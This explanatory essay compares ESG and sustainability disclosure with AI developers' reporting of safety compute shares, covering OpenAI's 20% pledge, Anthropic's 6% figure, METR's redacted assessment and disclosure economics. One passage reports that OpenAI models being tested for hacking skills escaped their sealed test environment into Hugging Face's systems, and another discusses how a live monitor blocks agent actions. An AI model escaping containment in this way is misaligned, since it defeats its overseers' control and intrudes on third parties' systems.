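# Lessons from ESG and Sustainability Disclosure for Reporting AI Safety Investment

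## Basic concepts: sustainability reports, assurance and safety-spending figures

A sustainability report, or ESG report, is a company's published account of its environmental, social and governance conduct. It typically combines figures (tonnes of carbon dioxide, litres of water, injuries per million hours worked) with prose about policies and targets. Companies have published such reports for more than thirty years. AI developers are now starting to publish figures on a much narrower subject, their safety spending. This is the money, staff time or computing power that a developer uses to make its systems safe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, contains an early example. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level.

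Investors read sustainability reports to decide where to put money, and regulators, customers, employees and campaigners read them too. Few of these readers can check the figures, because the meter readings, fuel invoices, accident logs and payrolls behind them stay inside the company. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing' became*, recalls that in the early 2000s every company measured sustainability in its own way, which made comparison impossible and deception easy. Common rules from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), and later the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), made comparison easier but did not give readers access to the underlying records.

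### The parts of a figure

Suppose a steelmaker reports 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel for 2025. The numerator is the carbon dioxide and the denominator is the steel. The reporting boundary is the rule that sets which entities, activities and dates the figure covers. It determines, for example, whether the figure includes a half-owned plant abroad or the power station that sells the company electricity. The dates make up the period, here one calendar year. If the steelmaker sells its dirtiest plant to a rival, the figure falls even though the sale doesn't reduce pollution.

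A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total, such as all the compute a developer uses for research and development (R&D). Compute is the computing power used to train, study or run AI models, often counted in chip-hours.

### Assurance and materiality

Readers cannot check a company's reported information themselves, so companies hire an independent practitioner to do it. This check, called assurance, tests the information management has compiled against stated criteria and ends in a published conclusion.

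The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing rules that many countries adopt, distinguishes two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the deeper check, close to a financial audit, in which the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state that the company prepared the information properly. Limited assurance is a lighter check, in which the practitioner states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. The IAASB staff's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance and compares it to a review of financial statements. Most jurisdictions that require assurance, or soon will, begin with limited assurance.

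The meaning of an assurance statement depends partly on its scope and criteria. Under the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), an engagement may cover all of the sustainability information or only part of it, so a long report can carry a clean conclusion that applies to only a few numbers. The company may also have written the criteria used to measure or evaluate that information. The practitioner must first judge whether the criteria are suitable, which, according to the IAASB staff, means they must produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This test is demanding, but several different definitions of the same quantity could pass it.

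Materiality is the test of whether information matters enough to its users that the company must report it. Companies apply it when they choose which topics to report, and practitioners apply a version of it when deciding whether a mistake could change a reader's mind. For example, leaving the largest plant out of an emissions total is material, while a rounding error is not. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text defines a misstatement to include omitted information and information that obscures the facts, as well as wrong numbers.

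### Greenwashing and safety-washing

Greenwashing means giving a misleadingly favourable picture of environmental conduct through false statements, vagueness or omission. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and reportedly spends little on its upkeep but many millions on television advertisements featuring it. The writer took the spending claim from a book critical of Chevron and allowed that it might be misleading, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. Such advertisements can mislead without saying anything false, and the preserve may even help the butterflies. The post makes a similar point about hotel signs that ask guests to reuse towels, which probably do a little good but also save the hotel money.

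The same post proposed the word "safetywashing" for companies and researchers who make their work look more helpful to AI safety than it is. Its example was a start-up training models to operate every software interface in the world, which described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The word may be older. A commenter under the post recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. The post's writer had searched for earlier uses and found little, so the likeliest history is that people coined it more than once, by analogy with greenwashing. In what follows, safety-washing means giving a misleadingly favourable picture of an AI developer's safety work. ("AI washing", the subject of Dhanorkar's article, is a separate habit: overselling how much AI a product contains or how well it works.)

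*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later gave the word a narrower research meaning, presenting capability improvements as safety advances. The paper's evidence matters for counting safety spending because it shows how hard it is to distinguish the two.

### Three units, and the work that fits no category

Safety work can be counted in money, in staff or in compute, and the three can give quite different answers for the same company.

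Spending figures can combine salaries, chips and grants to outside researchers into a single total, but outsiders rarely see them in any detail. When the research group Epoch AI split the spending of three AI companies into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and the rest, it could not separate out Anthropic's staffing costs. It also had to decide whether to count pay in shares, and chose to include it. That choice matters when a company's valuation is rising fast, because new share awards can make the same safety team look more expensive from one year to the next.

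Staff is the most intuitive unit, and probably the one becoming outdated fastest. A headcount misses an engineer who works on safety one day a week, unless the company converts everyone to full-time equivalents. It also misses work that AI systems do, so a team of ten people directing thousands of agents appears only as ten people. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 90% of Anthropic's measured AI R&D work involved Claude at the level of a collaborator or higher.

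Compute use leaves machine records, and Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Hours on old and new chips are not equivalent, so a company has to convert them to a common measure before adding them up. A harder problem is that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, a caveat from Anthropic that IT之家 also reports, so a compute share cannot represent the whole safety effort. A developer could employ many safety researchers and still show a small share, because studying a model's internals or writing a threat analysis uses little compute.

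Mixed-purpose work makes a model both safer and more capable, so it is hard to categorize in any of the three units. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions, which makes the model less likely to do something its user did not want and also makes it more useful and easier to sell.

Ren and colleagues measured how much safety tests overlap with capability tests. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the single statistical component that explained about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by that score and by their results on tests that researchers treat as measures of safety or alignment, and compared the rankings. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test meant to capture alignment with human preferences. The capability benchmarks correlated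 with each other at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench result just by training a bigger model.

The study covers models from 2024 or earlier and concerns test scores, not budgets, but the same difficulty applies to spending figures. If one training run raises both kinds of score, the chip invoice, the engineer's timesheet and the log of chip-hours all record one undivided cost.

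Some recent proposals use a strict rule to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count all compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure and would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capability work. Both proposals are meant to slow AI progress by limiting capability research, and a strict rule makes sense for that purpose. When the same rule is used to measure how much a company does for safety, it gives a minimum, and the true effort may be a good deal higher.

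### A hypothetical example

A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of R&D compute in a quarter. Of these, 6 units go to plainly safety work and 9 to mixed-purpose work. Outside R&D, it uses 15 more units to run misuse filters, which are models that screen customers' requests for attempts to do harm.

| What the developer counts as safety | Safety units | Total units | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
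| Plain safety research only | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Also mixed-purpose research | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Also misuse filters, added to both columns | 30 | 115 | 26% |

The developer could report any of these figures without lying. It can defend 6% as the strict count, and 15% because the mixed work did make the model safer and counting none of it would also be an error. It can defend 26% because filters protect the public now, whereas research may or may not do so later. The objection to 26% is that filters are a running cost of the product. Spending on them grows with sales, so a developer whose chatbot became popular would see its safety share rise without hiring more researchers.

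The denominator can affect the share as much as the numerator. Suppose the developer also uses 85 units to serve its customers. If it adds those to the total, the broadest definition gives 30 out of 200, or 15%. That matches the figure in the middle row but measures something different. Or suppose the developer doubles its R&D compute to 200 units next quarter for a large training run. The strict share drops from 6% to 3%, even though the amount of plain safety work hasn't changed.

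The strict share also depends on the reporting boundary. If the developer leaves out another 50 units of capability research run in a partner's data centre, the correct share is 6 out of 150, or 4%, rather than the reported 6%. Checking only the visible compute would not reveal this error. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore requires the checker to confirm both that the visible compute went where the company claims and that no hidden compute is running.

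A defensible number usually becomes safety-washing because its definition is missing. If a developer prints "26% of our compute goes to safety" beside a rival's 6% without saying that the two figures count different things, it misleads readers even though both figures are accurate. Assurance would not necessarily prevent this, because a practitioner who accepted the developer's own criteria as suitable could truthfully conclude that the 26% figure followed them.

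Publishing the components is an easy remedy. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, which also uses invented figures, reports 64% of all compute going to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D and 4% to misuse classifiers, with the rest serving customers or sitting idle. Readers can calculate from these figures that non-capabilities work is about 6% of R&D compute, or 8% of all compute if the classifiers are included, and can debate which percentage matters.

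### Inputs and outcomes

Even with better definitions, the main difference between the two fields would remain: carbon emissions are a physical outcome, while safety spending is an input. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, and if a company's emissions really fall, the thing readers care about has improved. An increase in safety spending may or may not make AI systems safer.

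So a change in a developer's safety share doesn't reliably show whether its safety work has improved. The share can rise because the developer wasted computing power on a fruitless project, or fall because researchers found a method that works better and needs fewer resources.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes how safety spending could reduce risk. Compute used for safety research would have to build knowledge, and that knowledge would have to lower the hazard from each new level of capability. In one version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This result depends on an assumed rate at which compute becomes knowledge and knowledge becomes protection. No company's report contains that rate, and no auditor could supply it. Gan also finds that committing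 in advance to a fixed safety share has little downside, except where the safety work also advances capability.

AI developers would find it hard to report safety outcomes instead of spending. Nobody can count the catastrophes that did not happen, and the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that several of the available test scores mostly track how capable a model is. Developers can count their spending today, although it shows only whether a company that talks about safety puts resources into it. Sustainability reports also include spending figures, such as the sums companies spend on pollution control, and these are a closer precedent for a safety share than tonnes of carbon are.

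## What AI developers have disclosed about their safety resources

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a new team looking for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate, based on measured use, that about 6% of its research compute in a single week had gone to safety. These figures can't be used to judge which company did more, because OpenAI's was a promise about computing power it had already secured, while Anthropic's was an estimate of past use.

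### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

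This account rests on the testimony of about six people familiar with the team's work, not on allocation records. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All of them said the allocation fell far short of 20%, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

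The pledge was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of work a year. The team would get 80 units over four years under the first reading and 20 under the second. It would also get 20 under the third, but it might get one unit a year until mid-2026 and 17 in the final year. On that reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

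The words "secured to date" also limit the base to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute then grew tenfold, from 100 units a year to 1,000, 20 units a year would be 2% of the new total. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power every year was expecting far more than OpenAI promised.

In a letter later in 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the secured compute "to AI safety over a multi-year period", that this had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. This reading greatly widens the reporting boundary, since product safety work, and perhaps much mixed-purpose work, could count towards a company-wide total. OpenAI could then give Superalignment very little compute and still keep its promise. The letter looks like a redefinition after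 the event, because in Kahn's account the announcement tied the compute to the problem OpenAI had created the team to solve. But the original wording was loose enough to allow this interpretation, and OpenAI had not promised to publish a tally that could settle the matter.

### Anthropic's one-week measurement

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. Anthropic released the figure on September 17, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Wheatley, the company said it wanted the public to know nearly as much as the leading developers do.

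The number depends on how Anthropic classified its work. It counted mixed-purpose work as capabilities and left out its safeguard classifiers, which are misuse filters. The strictest row of the earlier hypothetical table uses the same two rules. Under less strict rules, the developer in that table could have reported 15% or 26%.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because both rules lower it. That is fair as far as classification goes, since the 6% would include none of a large training job even if half the job's value lay in making the model safer. A company that mainly wanted to impress readers with its safety share would have picked looser rules. But Anthropic published the number as part of an argument for slowing AI progress, and a strict rule suits that purpose, as it does in Westover and Sheffield's later proposal. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little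 compute as negligible, which is reasonable for controlling the speed of AI development but not for measuring safety effort.

Measuring only one week adds an error that could make the share too high or too low. Large training runs start and stop, so the denominator can change a lot from week to week. One week of data isn't enough to tell whether 6% is typical of Anthropic's year or whether the share is rising or falling.

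Press accounts differ on what a second figure in the same release, about 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of Anthropic's R&D compute that went to AI-driven R&D, roughly the research that AI systems lead. Other coverage takes it to be the safety share within AI-driven R&D. If EconoTimes is right, the figure describes automation and has no bearing on safety spending. If the other coverage is right, safety's share of AI-driven R&D compute is about twice its 6% share of all R&D compute. AI-driven work would then have used at most about half of R&D compute, because 12% of half the total already accounts for the whole 6%.

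Even a precise compute share can mislead when safety work becomes more efficient. Suppose a safety team uses 6 of a company's 100 units of compute to test a new model for dangerous behaviour, then finds a way to get the same results with 2. If the company gives the other 4 units to capabilities research, its safety share drops from 6% to 2% although the testing is as good as before. Managers judged by that share would have a reason to keep the less efficient method.

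Anthropic released the compute figure alongside measurements of automation and of the oversight of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. IT之家 gives these results:

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D work that Claude led | About 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| Agent actions that a live monitor blocked | About 0.002% of more than a billion decisions | August 2026 |
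| Conversation records flagged for a closer look | About 100,000 | Each week |
| Flagged records sent to human reviewers | About 50 | Each week |

To get the automation figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated it. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product for much of the measurement. This may be the only practical way to grade so many tasks, but an error that Claude models share could go unnoticed in both steps.

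The oversight figures cover human attention, a safety resource that a compute share leaves out. People read about one in every 2,000 flagged records. The blocking rate, which works out at more than 20,000 blocked actions in the month, is hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor misses what they do attempt. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor catches planted examples.

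All of these figures are Anthropic's own estimates. The company said that outside evaluators would monitor such metrics in future.

### The October 2026 share filing

A percentage of compute does not show how much money is involved. Anthropic had an occasion to discuss money in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is written for investors and filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and false statements in it can bring legal penalties.

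According to the cover, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover includes no figures for the money, staff or compute devoted to that purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board, but this power does not set a minimum for safety spending.

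In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways, including $131 billion in hand, compute commitments of roughly $800 billion and the founders' voting power. None of the ten is a figure for safety spending. Taking 6% of the $800 billion would not give a sound estimate, because the 6% applies only to R&D compute in one week of July, whereas the commitments run into the future and also pay for serving customers.

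Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That is one reader's judgement, but Anthropic does have an incentive to do this. A large safety budget is evidence of good faith in a post about slowing down AI, but investors may see it as money that earns them nothing. A company with both audiences has reasons to describe its safety spending differently to each, and it can do so without contradicting itself because there is no common definition.

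US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety research. Delaware law also requires public benefit corporations to report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their stated benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress, which may include safety spending but don't have to. The law does not require an outside check unless the company's charter or bylaws do.

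### Other figures and comparisons

OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, unrelated to its 2023 pledge. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after a serious incident in July. Models that OpenAI was testing for offensive hacking skills had escaped their sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

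An overhead and a safety share have different denominators. If the monitored work takes 10 of a company's 100 units, a 20% overhead adds 2 units, so monitoring makes up about 2% of the new total. To convert one figure into the other, a reader needs to know what fraction of OpenAI's work the system covers.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks while the company strengthened and tested its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Neither percentage includes the cost of these delays. A delay like this can be more expensive for a developer than a year of safety experiments, yet it uses no safety compute. It could still raise the safety share by shrinking the denominator, if the paused chips sit idle and the company counts only chips in use. If other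 capabilities projects use those chips, the share stays the same.

Comparing the shares of compute that Google DeepMind and Meta devote to safety would require a consistent definition of total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes uncertainty about how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business rather than frontier AI. The same problem arises for Meta, which also uses AI chips to rank posts and advertisements. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is unclear whether to count compute at cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run the developers' models for their own customers and share the revenue. Including this compute would lower a developer's reported safety share.

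Outside estimates of spending do not show how much goes to safety either. Epoch AI's cost breakdown has no safety category, and its figures for Anthropic rely on press reports of the company's finances, including projections labelled "optimistic".

A survey can put the same questions to every company, which prevents each from choosing its own topics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses a panel of outside experts to assess eight leading developers. Its company survey has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, compared with sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release and three on the use of models inside the company. The companies still supply the answers, and their figures for the size of a safety team may not be comparable if each company decides for itself who belongs to the team.

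### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

The most detailed outside look at a frontier developer comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

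METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not checking the 6%. But anyone checking a safety share would need some of the same records, especially those on compute and headcount, and would face the same question about what they could publish.

METR was able to publish its main conclusion and many numbers. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from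 all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and state whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

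Anthropic explained that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and it carries some extra weight coming from a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the evidence that would help a rival is often the same evidence that a sceptical reader needs. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to weigh it. A reader who accepts the headline therefore relies on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained about the redactions in connection with METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

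Outsiders have already challenged the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses an existing model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then multiplies progress by about 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, and a published series for R&D compute would test that inference directly. It would also let readers convert the 6% safety share into an amount.

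Qualifications also disappeared as the result spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, compared the present with a nineteen-month period and had a wide range. A figure such as "6% on safety" could just as easily be repeated without the week it covers, its denominator or the classification rules behind it.

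Outside access to Anthropic's private risk report revealed a difference from the public version. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

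Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, but it did limit how far readers could check them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

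### The plan for embedded evaluators

Anthropic intends to make such access a standing arrangement. Its September release set out a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the compute share. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will do this on its own, but will carry out the rest of its slowdown plan only if the whole industry takes part.

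An embedded evaluator could test the 6% figure in ways no outside reader can. They could draw a random sample of jobs labelled as safety work and ask the researchers what each one was for. They could then do the same with jobs labelled as capabilities to see how much mixed-purpose work the strict rule leaves out. With access to several months of records, they could also check whether July 13 to 20 was a normal week. This would be easier if the company kept the kind of database Dean and Larsen propose, which records each job's chip-hours and describes its purpose.

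Much would depend on what the evaluator was allowed to publish. METR's right to disclose that a conclusion rested on hidden evidence is a useful minimum, because it keeps readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one. A safety share should also need less redaction than a study of research speed. An evaluator could confirm a figure of 6%, or report that 9% would be closer, without revealing a training method or the size of Anthropic's chip fleet.

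## What economic theory predicts about self-reported figures

No law required Anthropic to publish its 6% figure, and developers can choose not to disclose their safety share. Economists have studied voluntary disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly with models of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The models show when readers can trust a volunteered figure, what they should conclude from silence, and how publishing a figure, or punishing companies over it, can backfire.

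### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the true number. Economists call this result unravelling.

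For example, suppose no law requires disclosure and five developers have true safety shares of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Readers prefer a high share and can check any published figure. If all five developers stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 6%, so the developers with 8% and 10% gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 4%, so the developer with 6% publishes too, and then the one with 4%. The last developer can stay silent, but readers now know that its share is the lowest.

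The argument holds only if publishing and checking cost almost nothing, the seller knows the truth and cannot misstate it, and buyers think about why a seller is silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not falsify them, and noted that buyers must also be able to detect when he is withholding something.

Unverified safety spending figures don't meet the condition that disclosures can be checked. If nobody outside can inspect the compute logs, a developer that spends 2% can report 10% as easily as one that really spends 10%. Readers learn nothing from either figure, and the high spender can't distinguish itself. Readers also can't infer low spending from silence, because a reported figure would have proved nothing. Grossman describes this outcome, in which buyers judge all sellers alike because verification costs too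 much, as the "lemons" problem (after the slang for bad used cars).

A reported figure can be impossible to verify if it is loosely defined, even when outsiders can see the logs. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient can't verify this because "best" is not specific enough. Likewise, outsiders can't verify the share of investment that a company reports as safety if the company doesn't state what counts as safety.

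Another condition is that everyone in the audience prefers a higher figure. This is less likely to hold for AI developers than for apple sellers, because some investors do not want more safety spending. A developer with a high share might therefore not disclose it, and readers could not tell it apart from a developer hiding a low one.

Grossman's alternative for goods that buyers cannot inspect is a warranty on something they can observe. A driver cannot judge how well a manufacturer built a car but can tell when it breaks down, so a promise to pay for breakdowns can replace a verified claim about quality. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate the victims of specified incidents. This might work for a data leak, but it would not work for a catastrophe whose damages exceed the developer's assets, and much safety research is meant to reduce the risk of such catastrophes.

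### Greenwash under threat of audit

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, without saying anything false. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) treats greenwash as this kind of selective disclosure. One of its examples is the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it.

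The company in the model has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. When the report is due, the manager may know both results, one or neither, and outsiders cannot tell which. The manager can hide results but not invent them. An activist investigates any company that reports one good result and nothing about the other activity. If the company was hiding a bad result, the activist may find out and impose a penalty, such as a boycott.

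Everything turns on a company that knows it has one good result and one bad one. Suppose that a good result adds $10 million to its market value, a bad one adds nothing, and investors expect each activity to succeed with a probability of 80%. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas then give these values, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected penalty:

| What the company publishes | No penalty; manager learns 50% of results | Expected penalty of $10 million; manager learns 50% | Expected penalty of $10 million; manager learns 90% |
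|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good result | 16.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Both results | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Nothing | 13.3 | 12.7 | 5.7 |

Without a penalty, the company does best by greenwashing, even though investors allow for the chance that it is hiding something. The penalty stops the greenwashing, but in the middle column the company responds by publishing nothing, because investors already think well of it and can attribute its silence to the manager not having the results. In the last column, investors know that the manager almost certainly has the results and would take silence as concealment, so the company publishes both.

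No company greenwashes once the expected penalty is at least as large as the gap in value between a good and a bad result. A company with a mixed record then publishes everything if its expected success rate is below 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the probability that the manager learns a result in time, and nothing if the rate is above that. The threshold rises from 67% when θ is 0.5 to 91% when θ is 0.9, so the company in the table switches from publishing nothing to publishing everything. Lyon and Maxwell call companies above the threshold "uninformed greens" and those below it "informed browns". A brown company loses little by admitting a failure that everyone expected, and gains a lot from proving a success.

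As evidence for the prediction about brown companies, Lyon and Maxwell note that after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. This fits the prediction, though more space does not necessarily mean fuller disclosure.

For safety shares, the model implies that harsher criticism is most likely to silence a developer with a good reputation and poor internal records, much as some companies went quiet after new greenwashing laws. Better records would make silence harder to excuse, but in the model companies have no reason to invest in them, because a manager with bad news benefits from being able to plead ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that push companies to adopt environmental management systems, the internal procedures that track a company's impacts. The equivalent for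 an AI developer would be a duty to keep the job-by-job compute database that Dean and Larsen propose.

### Rewarding measurable work

Readers who reward a high safety share may also change the safety work itself. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. It opens with a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

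With one measured task and one unmeasured task, and leaving risk aside, the model gives a simple formula for the best reward per unit of measured work:

reward = B₁ − s × B₂

The best reward for an extra unit of measured work is B₁ − sB₂, where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work displaced. Suppose an extra unit of compute-heavy safety research, which is measured, is worth 4, and an extra unit of threat analysis, which uses little compute and is not measured, is worth 6. If the first displaces half a unit of the second, the best reward is 4 − 3 = 1, a quarter of the measured work's apparent value. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is 4 − 6 = −2, so pressure for a higher compute share does harm.

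Sometimes the two kinds of work help each other, which makes s negative. If each extra unit of compute led researchers to do half a unit more of threat analysis, the best reward would rise to 7. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was short of compute, may have been in this position. A developer whose researchers already have all the chips they can use is not, and a single figure for the safety share doesn't show which case applies.

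Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to offer no bonus when a vital part of the job can't be measured. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder racing for the bonus would skimp on care and advice, which the homeowner can't easily specify in a contract. Commercial clients can set and monitor quality standards, and their contracts often include bonuses for finishing on time.

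The model also covers a cruder response, which is to manipulate the measure itself. A developer could raise its share by relabelling mixed-purpose jobs as safety work, without reassigning any researchers. This wouldn't displace other work, but it would destroy any trust people had in the figure.

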